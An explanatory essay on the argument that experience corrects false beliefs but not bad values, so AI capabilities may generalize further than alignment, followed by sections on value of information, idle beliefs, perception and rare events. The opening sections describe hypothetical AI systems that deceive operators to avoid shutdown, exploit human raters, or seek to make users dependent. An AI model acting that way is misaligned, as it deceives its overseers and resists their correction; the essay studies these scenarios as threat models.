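# False beliefs that reality never corrects

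## Why reality is said to correct beliefs but not values

AI safety researchers disagree about whether a system that behaves well in training will still behave well once it is far more capable and works in situations its developers never tried. One argument for expecting worse behavior starts from a difference between beliefs and values. A false belief leads to failed predictions and plans, which give the agent repeated reasons to drop it. A bad value need not cause any such failure, because an agent can pursue a bad goal with perfectly accurate beliefs. If so, a system's abilities should carry over to new situations better than its good behavior does. This report calls this the reality-correction argument.

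The best-known statement of this argument is point 21 of "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons for pessimism about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the whole range of intellectual work. Eliezer Yudkowsky first posted the list in June 2022. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could end in catastrophe and keeps the list on its website. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gave a closely related version the same year, and the two restated it in the online supplements to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Beren Millidge, Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes have each published objections to parts of the argument.

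### Belief, value, capability and alignment

A belief is the attitude of regarding something as true. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, believing a claim typically disposes the believer to act as if it were true. This link to action lets people speak of a machine's beliefs without first settling whether it has an inner life. A value, in this argument, is a standing preference for some outcomes over others. It concerns what an agent is trying to bring about, as distinct from what it expects to happen. A capability is something a system can do, whatever the purpose. Alignment is the match between the goals a system pursues and the goals people meant it to have. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls goals misaligned when they conflict with human interests.

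An AI can know what its developers want without wanting it. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the subject, illustrates this with an ethics test. A system can give the answers its developers hope for without having human values, because knowing the right answers is a capability.

Philosophers have described an asymmetry between belief and desire without reference to AI. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the person wants it. So a belief that doesn't match the world is mistaken, but a desire that doesn't match it is only unsatisfied. For example, a hungry person in a house without food has made no error. Yudkowsky also argues that the mismatch between a false belief and the world sets off a process that removes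 the belief.

### Yudkowsky's version, premise by premise

He is referring to the process that produces modern AI. Developers do not write a system's beliefs or goals by hand. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, and score its outputs with a loss function, a formula that gives higher values to worse outputs. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates how a small change to each number would affect the loss, adjusts the numbers to lower it, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

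The argument's first premise is that there is one right answer to what the world is like. Yudkowsky writes of "a single answer, or a single bucket of answers" to three questions: what the environment is like, how to find out about it, and how each of an agent's possible actions would change it. The second question extends the premise from beliefs to methods of forming them. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that two minds with the same starting information will tend to make the same predictions as they get better at predicting. They give the example of several AI systems that each predict the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky. Whatever technology the systems use, the good ones will all predict blue, grey or the dark of night.

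The claim that predictions have an objective score has a mathematical basis. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the sky will be blue, and a trainer rewards the system with whatever probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. A system that answers "80 percent blue, 20 percent not" earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average (the supplement prints 0.64, which leaves out the second term). A system that answers "100 percent blue" earns 0.8, so this reward trains the system to be overconfident. The standard remedy is to score the logarithm of the probability. The average score for an answer of *q* is then 0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 0.8. An answer of 80 percent scores about −0.50 on average, and an answer of 99 percent scores about −0.93. Developers train AI systems on this logarithmic score, and they can apply it without knowing anything about the system's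 goals.

Next comes the claim that wrong predictions get punished, or in Yudkowsky's phrase that "reality hits back". The punishment is dependable because a false belief seldom has only one false consequence. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, imagine developers who want an AI to believe that the Earth is flat. With a young system and a carefully censored dataset, they might manage it. But the roundness of the Earth also shows in the way ships drop below the horizon, in the shadows from which Eratosthenes calculated the planet's circumference, and in the distances between cities, which do not fit together as they would on a flat sheet. To protect the belief, the developers would have to keep the AI away from trigonometry and shadows too, and that would cripple it. ("AGI Ruin" has an arithmetical cousin of this example, a system trained to say that 222 + 222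 = 555.)

The argument's third premise is that training repairs the faulty predictor, since punishment alone would not help if nothing changed in response. When a network predicts badly, the loss goes up, and gradient descent adjusts the numbers responsible. Yudkowsky claims that this corrects both wrong beliefs and a broken "belief-updater", his term for a bad way of learning from evidence. He adds that the repair is simple and fits easily with everything else the system uses to predict. That is plausible on his picture, since all the accurate parts describe the same world.

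A model can go on correcting its false beliefs after training stops. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, gives the example of a model that has picked up a false rule through an accident of its training data. The rule is that answers to problems involving logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. On a real task, the model applies the rule and gets a wrong number. The number conflicts with other results, or a program that depends on it does a bad job of modelling a suspension bridge in a storm. The model looks for the fault, traces it to the logarithm, and recalculates while ignoring its first instinct. It does this without supervision because its goal is a working simulation. The essay adds that the flaw must not be so large that the model can't think clearly enough to see what is going wrong.

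The fourth premise is that no such pressure exists for goals. Yudkowsky says that the choice of a utility function (a ranking of outcomes by how much an agent wants them) has "unbounded degrees of freedom and multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints". These fixpoints are the many different sets of goals that an agent would decide to keep if it judged them by those same goals. The Goodfire essay pairs the logarithm rule with a second flaw, this one in what the model wants. In this example, training meant to make the model nice instead leaves it wanting to seem nice, and also to make people psychologically dependent on it when it can. The model might correct the second desire on noticing it, if it conflicts with something else the model wants. But no bridge simulation fails because the model likes people to depend on it. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another of the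 book's supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares make the general point that an AI that repairs itself will repair whatever it currently counts as a flaw.

Developers give feedback on behavior as well as on predictions. They reward helpful answers and penalize harmful ones, so a system whose goals led it to behave badly in training would receive a lower score. Yudkowsky's premise is about systems whose goals produce good behavior in the cases developers test and bad behavior elsewhere. In training, these systems look the same as systems with good goals and receive the same score. In points 18 and 20 of the list, he also objects that the score for good behavior comes from people, who make systematic errors and can be deceived. A system that learned perfectly what its human raters reward would learn to exploit their mistakes as well as follow their intentions.

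Yudkowsky's evidence is a single historical case. Natural selection shaped human ancestors only for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives. Their descendants became able to reach the Moon, but their goals diverged from genetic fitness. For example, people enjoy sex and invented contraception. Yudkowsky concludes from this case and the four premises that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Generalizing here means continuing to work in situations unlike those of training.

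### Soares's attractor

Soares reaches the same conclusion in *A central AI alignment problem*, where he argues that good capabilities form something like an attractor. An attractor is a state that a system moves toward from many different starting points, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. Many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. A system trained on almost any demanding task will therefore drift toward the same general competence.

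But the attractor leaves open what the system is trying to achieve, which Soares calls a free parameter. Competence at planning is much the same whether the goal is to cure a disease or to start an epidemic. No second attractor pulls the goal toward what the developers intended. Soares thinks competence will even work against the developers, since an agent with nearly any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and that reason will gradually weaken any habits of obedience it learned in training.

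Soares illustrates what he expects with a story about a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. At first, the systems pursue objectives that the operators describe in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. Then one of them becomes able to master fields far outside its training, which Soares calls the "sharp left turn". OpenMind had earlier trained this system to stop convincing itself that bad situations were unlikely, and that correction survives the change. OpenMind had also trained it to accept shutdown, but this training fails so badly that the system will deceive its operators if deception helps it stay on. The first correction concerned a belief and the second a goal, and Soares considers the difference in outcome predictable.

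The belief in his example is wishful thinking, which people are notoriously slow to give up. Whether a capable AI would lose it so readily depends on what it takes for any false belief to go away.

### Four conditions of correction

"Reality hits back" compresses several events into one. Pulled apart, they come to four conditions, all of which must hold before experience removes a false belief:

1. The belief implies something observable.
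2. Someone makes the observation.
3. The believer traces the error to the belief.
4. The believer revises it.

This reference introduces the division to organize the material; neither Yudkowsky nor Soares uses it. While a network is learning to predict data, the training procedure carries out most of the steps on the list. The data supplies the observation, the gradient identifies which numbers contributed to the error, and the update changes them. A person has no such procedure running in the background, and neither does an AI system in use after training, so both must notice errors, trace their sources and revise their beliefs themselves.

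A cook believes that her oven runs cool, but its dial is accurate. She thinks the inside reaches only 160 degrees when the dial is at 180, so she sets the dial to 200 for any recipe that calls for 180.

Her belief meets the first condition because it implies that a loaf baked with the dial at 200 will look like the picture in the recipe, and that a thermometer on the shelf will read 20 degrees below the dial. She meets the second by baking the loaf and seeing that the crust is nearly black. The third takes more work because a black crust has several possible causes, including too much sugar in the dough, a tin that is too dark, a shelf that is too high, or a misprinted baking time. She tries another tin and then another recipe, and the crust still burns. Finally she buys a thermometer, which reads 200 when the dial is set to 200. She still has to stop adding 20 degrees, which can be hard.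 If she has told her family for years that the oven is to blame for her baking, she may prefer to conclude that the thermometer is broken.

The cook may also hold beliefs that her baking never tests. Suppose she thinks the factory that made her oven opened in 1950, when it opened in 1960. She would bake in exactly the same way if she knew the truth. This is an idle belief, one that changes none of the holder's choices, whether it is true or false. An archive somewhere may record the right date, but the belief implies nothing about how any loaf will turn out, so it fails the first condition, at least within the holder's own life.

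She may also trust the oven's safety switch to cut the power before a fault starts a fire. That belief has a definite observable consequence, but she can observe it only if a fault occurs, and most ovens never have one. Beliefs about rare events therefore tend to fail the second condition. So do self-confirming beliefs, which lead their holders to act so that evidence against the beliefs never appears. A cook convinced that her oven ruins soufflés doesn't make them, so she sees no evidence that she is wrong and stays convinced.

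With superstitions, the evidence arrives daily, and the problem is the third condition. A superstition is acting as if one thing causes another when it only happened to accompany it. If a cook once tapped the oven door twice before an excellent loaf and has tapped it ever since, she will take good loaves as confirmation and blame bad ones on the flour. The rule about logarithms in the Goodfire essay began similarly, with a digit that had merely accompanied the right answers, but the model traced that error to its source. The cook would find this harder, because tapping the door does no harm and produces no anomaly for her to investigate.

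Motivated beliefs, which a person holds because the conclusion is welcome, break the fourth condition. The cook who blames the thermometer has all the evidence she needs and can see where it points. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case, Aesop's fox, who fails to reach some grapes and decides that they were probably sour. They imagine that the fox keeps this belief and later turns down a rabbit who would fetch the grapes for almost nothing. He wanted the grapes enough to jump for them, but now he goes without them for the sake of his pride. They consider this inefficient and think the fox would do better to keep his predictions about the grapes separate from his failure to get them.

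## Idle beliefs that never affect what anyone does

A cook who is wrong by ten years about the age of the factory that made her oven will never burn a loaf because of it. Decision theory measures how much a fact matters to a choice by its value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns the fact before choosing. An idle belief, like the cook's, is about a question whose answer has zero value for every choice the holder faces.

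### What it is worth to know

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard argument about this quantity in a three-page note in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. A bettor can estimate a horse's chances from its jockey alone, or from the jockey and much else, and each estimate can be correct relative to its evidence. Good replied that a bettor who consults free evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who ignores it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of this argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and in an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

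Suppose an agent must pick one act *a* without knowing which of several hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on is true. Write u(a, Hᵢ) for how well the act turns out if Hᵢ is true. An agent that chooses at once takes the act with the best average, and expects

maxₐ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) u(a, Hᵢ).

Now let the agent first make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. After each result it revises its probabilities and picks the act that is best given that result. Before looking, it expects

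Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxₐ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) u(a, Hᵢ).

Multiplying P(Eₖ) by P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) gives the probability that both are true, so the two quantities become

- choose now: maxₐ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ and Eₖ) u(a, Hᵢ)
- look first: Σₖ maxₐ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ and Eₖ) u(a, Hᵢ).

The two lines differ only in where the maximum is taken. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for every possible result, while an agent that looks first can pick a different act for each. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize its citizens' total income after tax. If it can set a different tax regime in each state, it can't do worse than under the best uniform regime, since it could always apply that regime everywhere. The gap between the two lines is the value of the information. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when some single act is best, or tied for best, whatever the observation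 shows.

Suppose a commuter puts the chance of rain at 0.3, and rates carrying an umbrella as 1 unit of bother and getting wet as 5. If she must decide without knowing whether it will rain, taking the umbrella means 1 unit of bother for certain and leaving it at home means 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 on average, so she takes it. If she learns the truth first, she takes the umbrella only on wet days and expects 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 units. Perfect information is worth the difference, 0.7. Now suppose the rain in question is on a planet circling another star, again with probability 0.3, and she knows the day will be dry at home. She leaves the umbrella behind whether or not it rains on the planet, so finding out is worth 0.

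The test has to use the full answer, because weak evidence can be worthless even on a question that matters. The commuter carries her umbrella whenever she puts the chance of rain above 0.2. A vague forecast that would move her estimate only to 0.25 or 0.4 is worth nothing to her, because she would carry the umbrella either way, but knowing whether it will rain is still worth 0.7.

Using the holder's own probabilities can also mislead. If the commuter puts the chance of rain at *p*, she expects to lose *p* if she learns the truth first and the smaller of 5*p* and 1 if she doesn't. Learning the truth is therefore worth the smaller of 4*p* and 1 − *p*, which peaks at 0.8 when *p* is 0.2 and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. A commuter who is wrongly certain that it never rains would see no value in a forecast, and she would get soaked. Her belief isn't idle, since it decides whether she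 carries an umbrella. As Ahmed and Salow point out, Good's theorem concerns what an agent expects before looking, which may differ from what happens. Showing that a belief is idle therefore requires showing that the same act is best whether the belief is true or false, not just that the holder sees no point in checking.

Good's argument also assumes that looking is free, that it doesn't alter the thing in question, and that the agent revises its probabilities correctly. (Ahmed and Salow argue that an agent can have reason to prefer not to look when other assumptions behind the proof fail.)

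### Beliefs people recite and beliefs they use

People profess many things that seem to make little difference to how they live. To explain how a mind can store such beliefs, the anthropologist Dan Sperber (1997) argues in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* that the word "belief" covers two psychological states. Intuitive beliefs are stored in what he calls a data-base, whose contents the mind treats as facts and uses freely in reasoning and planning. For example, someone who hears the doorbell intuitively believes that there is a person at the door. A reflective belief is embedded in another belief that gives the person a reason to accept it.

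In one of Sperber's examples, a girl called Lisa hears her science teacher say there are millions of suns in the universe. She had always used "Sun" as the name of one object, so she can't quite grasp what her teacher means. She stores the belief that her teacher, whom she trusts on such things, said there are millions of "suns", whatever those are. A boy called Bob learns at Sunday school that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. He understands every word but has only the vaguest idea what the sentence means. Both children will repeat what they heard and agree when others say it.

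In *Reflective Beliefs* (2017), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier applies the distinction to everyday religion by comparing a Christian's belief that God knows everything with the same person's belief that there is a table in the living room. The belief about the table affects where people walk and put dishes, and how many guests they invite. Christians will say that God knows everything if someone asks, but they may still try to hide their thoughts from him or attract his attention. Mercier finds the same split in people who learned at school that the Earth goes round the Sun and still think of the Sun as rising in the east.

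Yudkowsky and Soares's flat-Earth argument that reality corrects false beliefs works only if the believer draws out the belief's many consequences. If someone remembers a statement only as "my teacher said that …" and never reasons from it, the statement can contradict much of what they know without causing trouble.

The belief that the Earth is flat also shows that a false belief can be in daily use and still do little harm. Sperber describes Cosmas, a sixth-century monk who had travelled widely before he took his vows. Cosmas wrote a treatise arguing that the Earth is flat, citing scripture and the supposed absurdity of people living on the far side. Sperber assumes that Cosmas also took this for granted when he thought about his journeys. Over most of the distances a traveller had to plan for, the best route would have been much the same on a flat Earth as on a round one.

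The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen makes a related distinction between factual belief and what he calls religious credence. In his account, a factual belief guides a person's actions in every setting, while a religious credence guides them mainly in settings the person treats as religious. A worshipper might act on a doctrine during a service but plan the working week without considering it. He also holds that people don't revise religious credences in response to contrary evidence in the way they revise factual beliefs.

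Reflective beliefs can affect what people do. In *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, a 2010 exchange with the anthropologist Maurice Bloch from Cognition and Culture, Sperber observed that people have died in religious wars for articles of faith they admitted they couldn't fully grasp. Whether paradise exists matters a great deal to a soldier who fights because he expects to go there. His belief escapes correction because he can't check it in time, which is a failure of the second condition. Bloch gives the example of a man who always pours a little rum on the ground for his ancestors. When he falls ill, he tries to remember when he forgot to pour it. He can't explain why the ancestors would want rum, but he acts on the belief at every drink. Some idle beliefs, meanwhile, aren't reflective. Sperber notes that nearly everyone believes there are no kangaroos on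 Jupiter, in the sense that they would agree at once if someone raised it. They don't need an authority to vouch for that belief, and it doesn't affect what they do.

### Whether an idle belief is a belief at all

Ramsey described beliefs as maps by which we steer. If a mental state must guide action to count as a belief, then idle beliefs can't exist. That would help the argument that reality corrects false beliefs, because every belief would affect some choice and so could go wrong in practice.

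One argument for counting idle beliefs as beliefs is that, on most accounts, a readiness to act is enough. The cook would use her date for the factory if a choice ever depended on it. Sperber argues that people do act on their reflective beliefs, because asserting something and agreeing with it are actions. He adds that a stricter definition would exclude much of what anthropologists and historians of ideas study, such as belief in the Trinity, and he sees no gain in explanation to make up for that loss. His main point holds under either definition, since there would still be two different ways of holding something true.

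But if assertion is an action, perhaps no belief that people voice is idle. Bob's belief about the Trinity determines what he says every Sunday. Whether it is idle depends on what he gets for saying it. If he wants only his teacher's approval, and she approves of the orthodox answer, that answer is his best choice whether or not the doctrine is true, and knowing the truth wouldn't help him. By contrast, if the cook entered a quiz with a prize for naming the factory's opening date, her error would lose her the prize. Political opinions often resemble Bob's answer, because friends reward the expected view and a single voter's mistake changes almost nothing. If Bob also cares about saying only what is true, the facts matter to him even without a prize.

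Idle beliefs can affect what people say. But they are still idle in the sense that matters for correction, because whether they are true makes no difference to how well the holder's choices turn out.

### How an idle belief stops being idle

A belief that is idle for one person can cost another person money, depending on what each has to decide. An engineer designing a probe for the distant planet also puts the chance of rain there at 0.3. A waterproof casing costs $1 million, and water damage would cost $5 million. The numbers match those in the commuter's umbrella problem, and knowing whether it rains there would be worth $0.7 million to her.

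A change in circumstances can also make a person's idle belief matter. Suppose the manufacturer of the cook's oven recalls every unit built in the factory's first decade, and hers dates from 1965. She believes the factory opened in 1950, so she assumes the recall covers ovens built up to 1959 and goes on baking. The factory actually opened in 1960, and her oven is on the list. Years of baking had given her no reason to look up the date. Because nothing prompts people to correct an error while it is harmless, they still hold it when it becomes harmful.

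This suggests one way capable agents might be better off than narrow ones. An agent with one simple goal can be wrong about nearly everything else and still achieve it, but each further goal brings new choices, and some of them will depend on facts that didn't matter before. If that is right, agents with a wider range of goals should have fewer idle beliefs. The best evidence comes from a dispute about perception. Perception isn't belief, but it limits which differences in the world an animal can form beliefs about.

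### "Fitness beats truth"

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, believes that evolution has not shaped our senses to show us the world as it is. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where a file's icon is useful because it hides the circuitry. In his view, natural selection favors only what helps an animal survive and reproduce, and animals will stop perceiving differences in the world that don't affect their survival or reproduction.

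He and his colleagues first tested the idea in simulated contests. In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010), pairs of agents competed for three territories, each holding some quantity of food. "Truth" agents saw the exact quantity, from 1 to 100. "Simple" agents saw only green if the quantity was above a threshold and red if it wasn't. Seeing more took more time and energy, so in the basic game the simple agent chose first and the truth agent used more energy. Under the paper's formulas, the best threshold is about 58. With it, a simple agent choosing first collects about 70 units on average, compared with about 75.5 for an agent choosing first with exact sight and 50.5 for one choosing blindly. Seeing one colour per territory therefore gives most of the benefit of exact sight, and once exact sight took enough extra time and energy, the truth agents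 died out. Good's theorem doesn't conflict with this result, because it covers only information that takes no time or energy to get.

The later "fitness beats truth" theorem leaves out these penalties. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of using the same sensory signals. The "Truth" strategy works out which state of the world most probably caused each signal, then picks the signal whose most probable cause is best for the animal. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages the benefit over all possible causes of each signal, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the signal with the highest average.

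Their worked example has three foods with fitness values of 20, 4 and 3. The richest food is rare, with a prior probability of 1/7, and the others have 3/7 each. An animal must choose between two signals:

| Signal | Chance it is food 1 (worth 20) | Chance it is food 2 (worth 4) | Chance it is food 3 (worth 3) | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5.0 |
| B | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 6.6 |

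The Truth strategy takes signal A to be food 2, which is worth 4, and signal B to be food 3, which is worth 3, so it chooses A. The Fitness-only strategy chooses B and does better. Prakash and colleagues then prove more generally that if fitness functions and prior probabilities are drawn at random from all the possible ones, Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction with a probability of at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of distinct sensory states. This lower bound is 7/9 for 10 states and about 0.98 for 100.

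The mathematics of the example is right, but the strategies' names are misleading. Both strategies receive the same signals and start from the same accurate probabilities, but the Truth strategy then discards everything except the most likely guess. A commuter who did this would see that rain has a probability of only 0.3, conclude that the day will be dry, and leave her umbrella at home. Her average loss would be 1.5, compared with 1 for carrying the umbrella, because she discarded part of what she knew. The Fitness-only strategy is ordinary expected-utility maximization, the procedure that Good's theorem assumes, and it needs accurate probabilities for the states of the world.

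Prakash and colleagues considered the objection that an animal's needs change. They replied that both strategies face the same fitness function at any given moment, so the ranking holds at every moment. That is partly true, but it depends on what the Fitness-only animal remembers. Suppose the value of the richest food drops from 20 to 0. An animal that still has the probabilities in the table can recalculate and find that signal A is now worth about 3.5 and signal B only 2.6. An animal that had stored only the old scores, 5 for A and 6.6 for B, would keep choosing B.

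### Agents with more than one goal

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when one perceptual system has to serve many goals. Their example is a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty, so a frog that cares only about eggs loses nothing if the two extremes look the same to it. But the best fly larvae live in fresh water, so once the frog also has to eat, it needs to tell fresh pools from salty ones.

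Their simulations used 11 resources in a fixed order and agents that saw each resource as either red or green. They called a perceptual system veridical, meaning faithful to the world, if every red resource was on one side of every green one in that order. Only about 1 percent of the possible systems qualify. Each generation had 1,000 agents, and each agent made 100 choices, with between 2 and 11 resources to choose from each time. An agent always knew which payoff function applied and picked the colour with the higher expected payoff, but it could not change how it saw the resources when the payoff function changed. Agents with higher total payoffs left more offspring, and the colours that offspring saw occasionally changed at random. Each run lasted 1,500 generations.

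With a single payoff function, the most common perceptual system at the end was veridical in only 8 percent of 1,000 runs, much as Hoffman's group had found. The figure rose to 12 percent with 5 functions, more than half with 200, and 97 percent with 2,000. These figures understate the effect because the variety of the goals matters more than their number, and many of the randomly drawn functions were nearly alike. Berke and colleagues tested this in a second set of runs, using just two functions and varying how much they overlapped. Perception was veridical in about 10 percent of runs when the two functions were almost identical, in 91 percent when they overlapped by half, and in every run when they overlapped by a tenth.

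The agents' perception was "veridical" only in a modest sense. The most successful agents split the resources into a lower and an upper half, and they couldn't tell the first resource from the fifth. The result also depends on perception staying the same when goals change. Berke and colleagues think human vision does stay the same, since a visual illusion persists after the viewer has measured the lines, but they acknowledge that the claim is controversial. They allow that Hoffman's account may fit an animal with very few goals, such as a dung beetle.

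Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, turns these simulations into a theorem that includes both sides' results. Suppose each task assigns a value *f* to every state of the world. The distance between two states, *v* and *w*, is the average of (f(v) − f(w))² over all tasks, with more weight on common or important ones. A perceptual system that merges two states loses accuracy if the distance between them is above zero, but not if it is exactly zero. For the frog that only lays eggs, the distance between a fresh pool and a very salty one can be zero. If half of its tasks now concern larvae, for which a fresh pool has a value of 4 and a salty one 0, the distance rises to ½ × 4² = 8.

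A distance of zero is the perceptual counterpart of an idle belief, since the difference between the two states affects no task. Dalla Riva proves that adding tasks never reduces the number of states that need separating. This supports the claim about wider goals, with two limits. Selection favors only the distinctions that the tasks require, so some idle differences remain unless the tasks together depend on every difference. And an agent with too few internal states to mark every useful distinction does best by dropping those that matter least.

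A learner who needs accurate knowledge may still not acquire it. *Dynamic Control Under Changing Goals*, by Todd Gureckis of New York University and colleagues, describes two experiments that varied how useful it would be for people to learn the causal structure of a changing environment. Such knowledge lets a person switch goals easily, just as a player who understands a videogame can lose on purpose. The participants did not build causal representations. Simulated evolution had 1,500 generations to find the better system, whereas a person in an experiment has only a short time and may get by with a rougher method.

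Dalla Riva means the framework to cover machine learning as well as evolution, and it suggests that modern AI systems hold relatively few idle beliefs during training. A language model has to predict text on almost every subject. If a document gives the opening date of an oven factory, a network that predicts the wrong date receives a worse score, although no cook would ever notice the mistake. Training doesn't penalize errors about facts that appear in no training text, and a network with limited capacity gains little from storing facts that appear only once or twice. After training, the score no longer applies, and errors have consequences for the system only if they affect the tasks people give it. A model used only to book flights can therefore keep the wrong date for the factory indefinitely.

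## Beliefs about rare and unrepeatable events

A cook's trust in her oven's safety switch matters in practice, because she ought to replace the switch if it has failed. But she may bake for decades without a fault that tests it, and baking successfully in that time gives her very little evidence that the switch works.

### What an uneventful record can show

If an event has probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the probability that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 1-in-1,000 event and 500 trials, that is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. If a thousand people each went through 500 such trials, about 610 would never see the event and could easily conclude that it doesn't happen. About 300 would see it once and estimate its frequency at 1 in 500, twice the true rate, and the other 90 would overestimate it by more. Their estimates would average about 1 in 1,000, but nobody could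 get that figure from their own count.

Statisticians also use the formula in reverse, to work out how high the rate could be after *n* uneventful trials. They find the *p* at which that record would have had only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. By this standard, 500 uneventful trials count against any rate above about 1 in 167, and lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials.

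Below the limit, the record barely helps distinguish one rate from another. Someone who starts out thinking rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million are equally likely will still give the higher rate a probability of 38 percent after 500 trials without the event. If the event would make her lose 10,000 units, her expected loss per trial is 10 units at the higher rate and 0.01 at the lower.

### Odds that people read and odds that they meet

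People often stop well short of 500 trials. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a series of choices between two gambles. Half the students read the payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, and each click drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for real money, at 2 cents a point. Four of the six problems came out as follows:

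| Option with the better average | Alternative | Chose the better average after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |

Students who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are, which is the usual finding, while students who sampled chose as if rare outcomes were less likely. The students who sampled took the first gamble despite its 20 percent chance of paying nothing, turned down small chances of winning 32, and accepted the risk of losing 32.

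Much of this follows from how little the students sampled. The median student clicked 15 times across both buttons. In the second problem, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the 32. Over all six problems, 78 percent saw the rare outcome less often than its probability predicts. When the rare outcome was good, only 23 percent of the students who had seen it less often than expected chose the gamble that offered it, compared with 58 percent of the rest.

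Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that the gap came from sampling error, and that the students had responded normally to unrepresentative samples rather than underweighting anything. Barron and Ursino (2013), who describe this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, hold that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. One piece of evidence for their view comes from the original experiment, where the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75 percent of final choices and the first half only 59 percent. A rare outcome is seldom among the latest few, so anyone who relies on recent experience will neglect it even after a long and representative sample. People do this even when they have read the odds. Offered a repeated choice between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to start with the certain loss and switch to the gamble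 within five rounds of feedback. Sampling error probably explains much of the original gap, but these people knew the odds regardless of the outcomes they saw. A differently built mind might not favor recent outcomes, though it would still be subject to sampling error when it had little data.

Other people's records can make up for a short sample. Hertwig and colleagues describe a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93 percent chance of never having seen such a seizure. Parents who look up the official figure learn of a risk that the doctor's experience would probably never reveal. An AI trained on a large share of published text starts with many such records.

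### The anthropic shadow

A catastrophe that killed everyone who could have recorded it would not appear in any record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate the risk of asteroid impacts or supervolcanoes from past frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate it. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could be alive to observe.

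Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, illustrates the effect with a simple model. In some period of the past, a huge eruption occurs with probability P, and if it occurs, the human line survives with probability Q. Among survivors, the probability of an eruption in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, then out of 1,000 planets, 500 have no eruption and 500 have one, but life survives on only 50 of the latter. Of the 550 planets with observers, 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their records. The true chance was 1 in 2, so an estimate based on those records would be too low by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit.

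The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts this arithmetic but thinks it leaves out half of the evidence. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he points out that a long survival is itself a sign that deadly events are rare. Suppose life has come through *n* periods and *k* eruptions. The probability of that record is

C × Pᵏ (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ,

where C counts the orders in which the eruptions could have come. The last factor doesn't contain P, so it has no effect on which value of P fits the record best. That value is *k*/*n*, the plain observed frequency, just as it would be for heads in a series of coin tosses.

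With one eruption in eleven periods, the best estimate of the chance of an eruption per period is therefore 1 in 11. Multiplying by 5.5 to correct for the shadow would raise it to 1 in 2, but this doesn't account for how unlikely life would then have been to survive. Life would have had a 0.14 percent chance of lasting eleven periods if the chance of an eruption were 1 in 2, compared with 39 percent if it were 1 in 11.

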